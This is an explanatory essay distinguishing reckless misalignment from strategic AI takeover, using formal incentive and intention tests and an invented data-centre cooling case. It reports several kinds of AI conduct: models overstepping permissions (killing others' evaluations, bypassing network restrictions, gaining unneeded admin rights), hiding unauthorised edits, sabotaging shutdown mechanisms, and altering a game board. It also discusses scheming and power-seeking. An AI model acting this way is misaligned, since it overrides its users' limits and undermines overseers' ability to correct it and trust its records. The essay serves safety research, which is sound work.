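# Reckless Misalignment and Strategic AI Takeover: How to Tell the Two Threat Models Apart

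## Two ways an AI system's wrong goal could end in disaster

AI agents are systems, today mostly built on large language models, that pursue a goal over many steps by running software, sending messages or operating equipment. A goal stated in words or numbers can leave out most of what the person who set it cares about. Training can also give a system tendencies that nobody chose. Either way, the result is misalignment, meaning that the system acts on aims or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend and would not endorse. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, uses much the same definition but mentions only goals. The definition should also include dispositions, because an agent can have exactly the goal its user gave it and still tend to ignore limits while pursuing it.

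Most misalignment does little harm. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and someone notices and restores the test. The larger worry is catastrophe, which here means at least thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There is no standard threshold. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggested more than a trillion dollars in damage as the threshold for a high-impact failure.

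A threat model is a detailed account of how a particular harm could happen. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of AI threat models, splits several of them into a development model (how developers end up with a dangerous system) and a risk model (how that system then causes harm). The same badly chosen goal could lead to harm in either of two ways. In strategic takeover, misaligned agents deliberately gain lasting control over people and institutions. In reckless misalignment, misaligned agents never seek control, but they cause a catastrophe by pursuing their assigned goals without regard for the damage.

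### Where the takeover picture comes from

An instrumental goal is a goal an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as a person saves money to buy a house. The takeover threat model starts from the idea that some instrumental goals help with nearly any other goal.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. A sufficiently advanced system would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated self-protection with a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that.

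The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The argument therefore doesn't require a machine that wants to dominate. An agent that cares only about computing decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather resources without limit and remove threats to itself. Bostrom added in a footnote that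 people might be potential threats and are certainly physical resources.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea famous through the paperclip maximiser. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version in which a very powerful AI makes exactly the million paperclips its makers wanted but can never be fully certain of its count, so it eventually converts the solar system into equipment for recounting them.

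Such an agent would seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Power-seeking is gaining or keeping power, beyond what anyone authorised, because it serves the agent's goals. A model might also favour power when it has no task, and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests for each possibility separately. One test uses multiple-choice questions about power-related actions in situations where the model has nothing to complete. The other gives the model a task to carry out as an agent and checks whether it seeks power as a step towards finishing it. The classic arguments concern this second kind of power-seeking.

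Carlsmith turned the reasoning into a six-step argument about the years up to 2070. The systems that worried him would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, would make and carry out plans, and would have "strategic awareness", meaning a reasonably accurate grasp of what gaining power over people would bring about. He put the chance of this kind of existential catastrophe at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Both estimates are subjective, and he called the first highly unstable. His contrast with ordinary technological disasters is more useful for sorting cases. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas agents that seek power would work against the clean-up.

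Such agents would also have a reason to look harmless until they were strong enough. This would be scheming, which here means hiding misaligned aims from developers in order to pursue those aims later. Other researchers define the term differently. *Scheming in the wild* uses it for any covert misalignment, including coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files and lost important ones. To count something as scheming, annotators for *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for language-model agents, must find both deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power.

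The reach of the convergence argument is still disputed. Bostrom allowed that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has no easy way to acquire resources or is surrounded by rivals of similar strength. A commentary in AI Frontiers cites 2024 work by J. Dmitri Gallow of the University of Southern California, who found "grains of truth" in the thesis but thought that calling catastrophe the default outcome was a vast overstatement. The commentary also points out that language models learn by imitating human text and do not behave like maximisers of anything. It warns, however, that newer reasoning models, which training optimises for correct answers to checkable problems, may behave more like maximisers.

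*Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,680 runs in which ten models worked in simulated file systems where a shortcut would break an important user instruction. Models sometimes broke the instruction for instrumental reasons, but rarely, and not necessarily because they were planning strategically against people. This is weak support for the takeover threat model, since breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from wanting control. The low rate in these models also gives little reassurance about more capable ones.

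### Where the side-effect picture comes from

An AI system with a wrong goal could also cause a disaster without trying to take control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out five practical research problems, including "avoiding negative side effects". A side effect here is a harm that an agent's action causes but that does not help the agent reach its goal. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and the most effective route runs through a vase of water. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, even though breaking it does not help move the box.

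An objective that covers only one feature of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it might cause major disruption to gain "even a tiny advantage" at the task. For example, a designer may write "move the box" but mean something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense".

Penalising the robot for breaking the vase does not protect anything else in the room, such as the electrical sockets and walls. The designer could instead penalise any difference between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then have a reason to resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people in the room. A crude fix for the robot's indifference to its surroundings can therefore produce an agent that tries to keep them unchanged, which is close to the controlling agent in the takeover threat model.

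Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent simply for having influence. A cleaning robot trained that way would, for example, leave its water bucket outside a server room, because having the water there would enable it to do damage. Perhaps the best-known measure of such influence is empowerment, the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's potential future actions and its potential future state. Loosely, it measures in bits how precisely the agent could control what happens next. An agent that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the electricity to a million houses. Reckless misalignment depends on there being cases like this, in which an agent has almost no power by that measure but can still do enormous harm.

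*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately used modest examples, such as office robots, on the grounds that talk of superintelligence could lead to speculation without precision. But it also noted that systems in direct control of industrial processes could cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct.

### What Anthropic meant by "reckless"

The word "reckless" came into wide use through a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) describes the model as the best-aligned the company had released, but also as the one that likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountaineering guide, whose clients attempt harder climbs, where the extra danger can outweigh the guide's extra caution.

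On rare occasions, mostly in earlier versions, the model took "reckless excessive measures" to finish a difficult task. A researcher asked it to end one evaluation running on a server, and it took down every other user's similar evaluations as well, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another user asked for a code-related file for internal use, and the model posted it publicly. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that it uses "recklessness" as shorthand for cases where the model appears to ignore explicit or common-sense safety-related constraints. It uses the term somewhat loosely and does not generally mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. In ordinary speech, calling a driver reckless implies that the driver knew the risk and took it anyway, but Anthropic's use of the word does not imply this about the model.

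Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the incidents were attempts to solve the user's task by unwanted means rather than to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. Part of the evidence comes from training, where the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every instance the company observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

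The concealment is harder to classify. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. One edited files without permission and made sure the changes would not show in the project's history. This is probably scheming by the broad definition in *Scheming in the wild*, but the *SchemeArena* test requires a long-term goal of power or self-protection, and Anthropic found no sign of one. That finding deserves some caution because Anthropic was judging its own product, and because its 24-hour alignment check before internal release missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later in monitored use.

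Anthropic's footnote describes a kind of action, and "reckless misalignment" has no agreed definition as the name of a threat model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "goal misalignment", where agents fulfil the stated objective but violate implicit constraints, and "strategic oversight subversion". From here on, a reckless action is a harmful action that an agent takes in pursuit of an assigned goal while ignoring stated or common-sense limits. Reckless misalignment is the threat model in which misaligned agents cause catastrophe through such actions without seeking power. This definition is narrower than Anthropic's usage because it requires catastrophic scale and excludes power-seeking.

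### One cooling bill, four outcomes

An invented case is easier to start from than a real incident, because real incidents are hard to characterize. Experts quoted in Scientific American disagreed over how to describe hacking by AI agents in flawed or deliberately permissive environments, and one objected that "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the hacking.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its data centre's cooling bill. The agent operates pumps and valves, and water from a nearby reservoir cools the building more cheaply than electric chillers do. Four things could go wrong.

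- Version A: the agent draws on the reservoir until it is empty, and the town that drinks from it has no supply. Water is not in the agent's objective.
- Version B: a lock on one valve stands in the way, and the agent has no permission to open it. It overrides the lock, finishes the job, then restores the lock and gives the access back.
- Version C: the agent takes standing control of the town's water utility, so that nobody can change the settings that keep the bill low.
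- Version D: the agent misreads a sensor, opens a gate and floods a district. It was trying to do what the company wanted and had a false belief about the water level.

Version A is a small-scale example of reckless misalignment. Leaving the town without water doesn't help the agent cut the cooling bill, and any human engineer would have known from common sense to stop. Version C is power-seeking, and it would become strategic takeover if the agent's control spread to people and institutions generally and lasted. Version B is task-scoped escalation, in which the agent takes access that nobody granted but uses it only to finish the assigned task. Version D is an honest mistake, in which an agent trying to do what its users want causes harm through a false belief or lack of skill. None of the four is a catastrophe at the scale described, but the same conduct across a national water system could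 be. It is unclear whether version A could reach that scale without turning into version C, since Alex Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because of incentives to seek power.

Telling these cases apart matters because the agents would give different warning signs and call for different safeguards. An agent that drains a reservoir out of indifference has no particular reason to hide it. The gauge shows the falling level, and the remedies are to cap how much water the agent may draw and to require a person's approval for anything hard to reverse. An agent that is taking over the utility has a reason to behave well until its control is secure, so good conduct counts for less as evidence. The safeguards have to work against an opponent, which means the agent must be unable to widen its permissions, edit its logs or reach its off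 switch. The overridden lock would show up in access records and calls for tighter permissions, while the misread sensor calls for a second sensor and better testing. An operator who mistook the takeover for indifference might add conserving water to the agent's objective and leave it in charge of the utility.

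## Was the harm a side effect or a means?

A town ends up worse off in both versions A and C of the cooling case, but only in version C does the harm, the town's loss of control over its water utility, serve the agent's goal. Four questions help identify this difference in a real case.

1. Did the harm, or any control the agent gained, help it reach its goal?
2. Would the agent have acted the same way if the action had brought no gain in control?
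3. Did the agent keep what it gained after the task?
4. Did the agent resist or evade correction?

In version A, the dry taps don't help lower the cooling bill. The agent would have drawn the water whether or not doing so gave it control of anything. It gained no new control, and nothing suggests it would have stopped an operator from closing the intake. In version C, taking over the utility would have been pointless if the town's staff could still change the settings. The agent keeps its control indefinitely, and locking everyone else out already resists correction.

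An agent can also use harm as a means without gaining control of anything. Suppose it shuts off a hospital's water to raise the pressure in the data centre's own pipes. The hospital's loss is what helps the agent, but it leaves the agent no better placed to do anything else. This is a reckless action even though the harm was a means, because the agent ignored an obvious limit and did not seek power. An agent can also gain control as a by-product. It might ask for permission to open one valve, receive rights over the whole network from a careless administrator, and never use them. So whether a case points towards strategic takeover depends on what the control did for the agent. There are formal measures for whether a gain in control is broad enough to count as power.

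Knowing that the harm was a means still matters for prevention. If an agent drained a reservoir for cheap cooling and was indifferent to the harm, another source of cheap cooling would serve it just as well. But if it drained the reservoir because it needed a hospital to lose its water, it has a reason to look for another way to cut the supply when someone locks one valve.

### What the task rewards

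Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out a formal way to ask whether influencing something would help an agent. They drew the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. The diagram contains a decision D, which the agent makes, and a utility U, which it tries to make as large as possible. Any other variable can stand in the place of X. For version A the diagram has two branches:

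- decision → reservoir water pumped through the building → cooling bill → utility
- reservoir water pumped through the building → the town's water supply

The town's supply is a dead end, since no arrow leads from it to the bill. In version C the harm is a link in the chain:

- decision → the town's staff lose control of the settings → the settings stay where the agent put them → cooling bill → utility

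An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists when influencing X is a way for the agent to gain utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from D through X to U. Without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. With a path, an incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the quantities. Their definition amounts to requiring that, for every optimal policy,

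$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0$$

- $\pi$ is a policy, the rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does, and $\pi^*$ is an optimal one.
- $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes when it decides.
- $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything left to chance.
- $X_d$ is the value X would have had if the agent had made some other decision, d.
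- $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if X took that value while its actual decision kept all its other effects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's utility is the money saved on cooling and that the reservoir water saves 4 million dollars compared with running the chillers. If the town gets the water it would have had under the chillers and nothing else changes, the agent still saves 4 million. The difference in the formula is zero, so there is no incentive to dry out the town. In version C, suppose that taking over the utility also saves 4 million, but that the agent would save only 1 million if the staff kept control, because they would soon change the settings back. The difference is 3 million, so there is an incentive to control the settings.

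Everitt and colleagues point out that their concept excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces. So a harm can be certain and foreseeable and still be a side effect.

The result depends heavily on what the diagram includes. Version A looks like pure indifference partly because its diagram leaves out the townspeople's reactions. Suppose they notice the dry taps, complain, and get the company to switch the agent off. The diagram then has an arrow from the town's supply to complaints and another from complaints to the bill. The path criterion now allows an incentive on the supply, but that incentive is to keep the town supplied or to stop the complaints from reaching the company. The formula shows only that the influence matters to the agent's utility, not that the harm helps. An investigator should draw people's likely reactions into the diagram, then check whether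 each influence raises or lowers the agent's utility.

The method also requires knowing the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit but think it is partly manageable, because many of the causal relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. They add that their results do not help compare the strength of two incentives.

A diagram can also suggest a remedy. In their example, a system that recommends posts is rewarded for clicks, and posts can change a user's opinions in ways that produce more clicks. The path through opinions gives the system a reason to manipulate users. Their fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The cooling agent could similarly be scored on the bill it would have run up under the settings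 the town had chosen.

### Why the agent chose the action

An incentive is a feature of the task, and an agent may fail to notice it or act for some other reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for artificial agents in terms of the agent's own reasons. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would not want to light the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still want to light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. He knew the fire would destroy it, so an agent can foresee a side effect in this sense.

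This is what lawyers call direct intent. Ward and colleagues contrast it with indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. By that broader definition, Bob did intend to destroy the car, and an agent that knew about the town intended to dry it out. Direct intent is the useful notion for telling the two threat models apart because it separates what an agent was after from what it was willing to cause, though it does not settle whether the agent is to blame.

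The formal version compares the policy $\pi$ that the agent followed with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$ that it could have followed instead. Its main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the variables in a set Y, which must include the outcome under judgement, still came out as they would have under $\pi$. The variables are fixed this way only in the settings in W, where a setting is one complete way that chance could turn out. To exclude irrelevant outcomes, Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller choice satisfies the condition.

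In version A, using the invented numbers, the agent expects to save 4 million by using the reservoir. If it ran the chillers and the taps went dry anyway, it would save nothing. That is less than 4 million, so the condition fails and the agent did not intend the drought. In version C, the alternative is to ask for the cheap settings and leave the staff in charge. If the staff were unable to change the settings, this would also save 4 million, so the condition holds and the agent intended the staff's loss of control.

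Everitt and colleagues break the link between an action and its result by keeping the agent's action and removing the result, while Ward and colleagues keep the result and remove the action. Asking whether the agent would have acted the same way without a gain in control is closer to the first method. An investigator can use either, but only a simulation is suitable for giving a suspect agent control to see whether it stops causing harm.

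The list of settings excludes control gained by luck. If a storm wrecks the utility's control room and leaves the agent as the only operator, the agent ends up in control whatever it does, so in that setting it did not intend to gain control. The model also has to represent the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues use the philosophers' case of Louis, who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Similarly, an agent that did not know the reservoir supplied a town could not have intended the drought, and its case might belong with the honest mistakes.

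Ward and colleagues also proved that intention meets the path criterion, meaning an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. So the diagram is an easy first check, and only outcomes on such a path need the harder test.

Nobody can read an agent's beliefs and utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioural version of their definition. The agent intended an outcome if its policy changes when that outcome is fixed in advance. The two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally whenever an outcome is fixed this way and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better.

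Researchers applied the method to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far right of the level. In those experiments, one trained agent ran to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin and so had intended to get it. The researchers also tested GPT-4. When asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it urged the user to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts and did not measure how reliable the method is.

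### What Carlsmith counts as power-seeking

Carlsmith focuses mainly on misaligned power-seeking, which he defines as an AI system's active efforts, caused by a problem with its objectives, to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend. His example of harm without power-seeking is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to work out how to supply town A better, or if it resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

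To decide whether the agent made "active efforts", we ask whether the control helped and whether the agent would have acted the same way without it, because power gained by luck involves no effort. To decide whether it held on to power, we ask what it kept and whether it resisted correction. These four questions don't cover whether the designers intended the gain, which depends on what they authorised, or whether the cause was a flawed objective, which depends on ruling out a mistake.

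Carlsmith mostly discusses power as a means to other ends, but he allows that training might produce a system that wants power for its own sake. The diagram covers that case too, with an arrow running directly from control to utility. He also grants that some misaligned power-seeking is not especially dangerous, as in an example he credits to Ben Garfinkel, where a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise stays open to human instruction. This suggests that resistance to correction is better evidence of how dangerous the power-seeking is than of whether it occurred.

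### Where the questions give no clean answer

The same harm can look like a means or a side effect depending on how an investigator describes it. Suppose an agent lowers a building's bill by cooling it with water from a reservoir, which leaves a town without water. The harm looks like a means if the investigator's causal diagram has a single box, "the reservoir empties", with an arrow to the bill. It looks like a side effect if the diagram has separate boxes for "water flows through the building" and "the town has no supply". Ward and colleagues' test supports the second diagram. If the reservoir were going to empty anyway through a cracked dam, the agent would still have to cool the building, so it needed the flow of water, not the empty reservoir. A good rule is to name the loss to people and the thing the agent used separately, and to test each one.

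A harm can also help an agent without being the reason it acted. Suppose the drought drives people out of town, so fewer of them complain about the data centre. The agent did not drain the reservoir for that reason, and in a single incident it is fair to treat the harm as a by-product. But if runs in which people leave score better, training may reinforce whatever produces those runs, and a later version could come to rely on the effect.

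An agent may also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, but would keep her money if she got only one of these. Testing outcomes one at a time can miss such reasons, so their full definition considers sets of outcomes. Ten outcomes already form 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

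A case in the same paper shows how the behavioural test can misfire, even though it seems to avoid the problem that nobody can observe a model's goals. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. The model may not have recognised the recipe until the user named it, so that the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or the sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against avoiding harm. Either way, an edit meant to hold one outcome fixed changed something else. Similarly, telling the cooling agent that the utility's settings are frozen could also signal that someone is worried about them. A sensible control is a second edit that mentions the settings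 without saying they are frozen.

**A model's written reasoning may not show its motive.** Many current models write out reasoning before they act. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses that reasoning to separate harm that was an intended goal from harm that resulted from a mistake in pursuing a harmless goal. A foreseen side effect fits neither category, because the agent neither aimed at it nor caused it by mistake. The written reasoning may also be incomplete. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran an automated search for odd model behaviour and tested explanations by editing the prompts. In reasoning models they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning, including cases where the reasoning did not reflect the actual cause. *Interpreting Model Reasoning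 through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared a model's word-by-word probabilities under two prompts and similarly found influences that the model's text did not mention.

Sometimes the harm comes from something other than a goal, and anyone looking only for a hidden aim would miss the cause. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. They traced this to a line in the model's standing instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

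**Agents without a single goal.** The case for expecting AI systems to seek power assumes that they will have goals and be able to pursue them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. The behavioural test for intention is so permissive that even a thermostat passes, since it stops heating a room that is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

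The distinction between side effect and means applies unevenly to language models. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same conflicts in several forms. In each, the model had to cause a harm or lose its assigned goal, so the harm was a means by design. A fictional backstory made the model more likely to refuse. Answering with a software command instead of free text raised the rate of harmful choices, and having to discover the facts for itself lowered it. Even so, the backstory largely preserved the order of the conflicts from most to least risky, and two scores, one for the importance of the goal and one for the severity of the harm, together explained more than half of the variation in conflicts held back for testing. For an agent like this, reporting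 how often it seized control, and under which conditions, is more accurate than declaring what it wanted.

### What an outside investigator can find out

Whether the harm or the control helped the agent achieve its goal is the easiest thing to establish without access to the model. An investigator needs the agent's instructions, a log of its actions and someone who understands the pumps, the network or whatever else the agent touched. But the instructions show only the assigned goal, and training may have given the agent other tendencies.

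To find out whether the agent would have acted the same way without a gain in control, investigators need to run it again with the same model version, instructions and surroundings. One set of runs repeats the original situation. Another changes only the gain, for instance by letting the agent open the valve through a one-time permission that expires at once. Karvonen and colleagues show why each set needs many runs. In their tests, Google's Gemma-3-27B model misdescribed a small program in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they gave two parameters neutral names. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the rate shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it shifted by 15 points or less. They also set aside behaviours that changed for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. A full investigation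 cost them roughly one or two dollars, but they mostly used ordinary chat prompts, and rebuilding a water network in simulation would cost far more.

Access to a model's internals may help less than one would hope. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI system predict the effect of a prompt edit better than it could from the transcript alone. Their test did not let the tools alter the model, so it does not rule out methods that do. Still, an outsider with limited bargaining power is probably better off asking for permission to rerun the model than for access to its internals.

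An investigator rerunning the scenario should change how useful the control is to the task before trying more dramatic wording. In *Instrumental Choices*, making a forbidden shortcut more useful or indispensable to the task increased violations more than raising the stakes in the prompt did. A low repeat rate can also mislead. Jaipersaud and Creager found that when their model had to act step by step in a simulated environment, harmful action was rare mostly because many runs never reached a decision either way. Counting those runs as refusals would make the agent seem more cautious than it was.

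Investigators can learn what the agent kept from records of accounts, credentials, running programs, copies and changed permissions. These records do not depend on what the agent says about itself, provided that it could not edit the logs. Leftover access does not prove a motive, because nobody may have told the agent to clean up. Investigators can also check whether it left behind things of no value, such as temporary files. An agent that deletes its temporary files but keeps an administrator's password deserves more suspicion than one that leaves everything behind.

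The evidence on resistance to correction is the record of stop commands and what the agent did after each one. Resistance alone doesn't show a lasting aim. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot resists being switched off only because it has to fetch the coffee. Its resistance is a means, but only to finishing one errand. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended partly on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. An investigator can therefore rerun the case with a clearer stop instruction, and again with the task already complete. An agent that stops in both reruns was probably protecting its unfinished work or misjudging which instruction took priority.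 If it still resists with nothing left to finish, its resistance is much harder to explain that way. If nobody tried to stop the agent during the incident, the logs are not evidence that it would have complied.

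## When does acquiring resources count as power-seeking?

An agent that rents a computer to finish a calculation has gained control of something because the control helps with its task. Nearly every task needs resources of some kind, so if that were enough for power-seeking, every useful agent would be guilty of it. Suppose the cooling agent also has to forecast the next day's heat, and good forecasts need more computing than it has. It could behave in three ways:

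- The renting agent rents twenty extra servers overnight, within its budget, and releases them in the morning.
- The hoarding agent keeps 200 servers running for months, most of them idle, in case a later forecast needs them.
- The blocking agent changes the company's booking system so that no other team can reserve servers and its own forecasts never have to wait.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, defines power-seeking as the tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help achieve goals, whatever those goals are. All three agents meet that definition, and so does a company's purchasing department. The definition works for arguments about what capable systems in general will tend to do, but it can't separate resource acquisition that counts as power-seeking from acquisition that doesn't.

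Five narrower criteria can help. Two are part of what power-seeking means here: the resources are useful for many other goals, and the agent wasn't authorised to acquire them. The other three are evidence about why the agent acted and how dangerous it is: whether it took more than the task needed, kept the resources afterwards, or took them from others.

### More than the task needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task requires. They had language models administer a sandboxed Linux computer and set a minimum of resources and permissions for each task. They counted only what went beyond that minimum, so gaining extra permissions that the task required didn't count. For example, if a model has to create a user who can only read the logs and also gives itself full administrator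 rights, that is a sign of power-seeking.

Seven models attempted 2,800 tasks. A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers agreed on 40. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5.6% depending on the model. The judge also flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt openly told a model to gain privileges, so it can spot blatant cases. But the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had cleared and assumed it was right about the rest. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models under test.

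An investigator can apply this criterion without guessing at motives, but it can be hard to decide what a task needs. This was uncertain for the judge as well as the models, and the judge at first flagged too much, so Azarm and colleagues revised its instructions. They also had it overlook unneeded administrator commands where using them is standard practice. The rates therefore depend partly on what system administrators regard as normal.

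An agent can also exceed its task out of confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of overstepping, and Azarm and colleagues attribute part of this to hallucination. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it would start the next, guessing at what it involved. Models also overstepped more often when they were struggling, at a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% in tasks that took five or fewer. Many of these excesses may have been attempts to get past an obstacle, though longer tasks also leave more room for confusion.

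Some goals have no upper limit, so no amount of resources is more than they require. If a company asks an AI for the most accurate forecast possible, the 200th server may still help a little. Small acquisitions can matter too, since one administrator's password could give the AI more power than 200 idle servers.

### Useful for many other goals

A resource gives an agent power only if it would help with goals beyond the current one. The reservoir water in version A cools the building but has little other use to the agent, whereas servers, money and passwords are useful for almost any goal.

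This criterion excludes some behaviour that researchers treat as a sign of power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that experiments often measure power-seeking through stand-ins, such as refusing to shut down or winning by illegitimate means. One of its examples is chess-playing agents that sometimes altered the board, especially when told they could not win by normal play. This behaviour does not meet the criterion because a better position on the board is useful only in that game.

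Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the ability to achieve a wide range of goals into a number, which they write in capitals as POWER. They used it to prove a theorem about how often the best course of action seeks power, but the measure can be used separately. In their model an agent moves between states, which are complete descriptions of its situation, and collects a reward in each. A goal is a reward function, a rule that gives every state a number. The POWER of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

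$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

- $s$ is the state whose POWER we want.
- $R$ is a reward function, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, which says how likely each possible goal is. The rewards must stay within fixed bounds.
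- $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over goals drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now.
- $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent could collect starting from $s$ if its goal were $R$.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

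In a toy case, the reward of every state is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose first that $s$ leads to only one lasting outcome, a state that the agent can never leave, with reward $r$. The agent collects $\gamma r$ on the next step, $\gamma^2 r$ on the one after, and so on, for a total of $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $r$. The average value of $r$ is 1/2, so $s$ has a POWER of 1/2.

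Now suppose that $s$ leads to three lasting outcomes. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language introduction to the measure, uses eating candy, eating a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Whatever its goal, the agent picks the outcome with the highest reward, so POWER is the average of the largest of three draws. The chance that all three are below $x$ is $x^3$, so the average is

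$$\int_0^1 (1-x^3)\,dx = 1-\tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

In general, $k$ lasting outcomes give a POWER of $k/(k+1)$.

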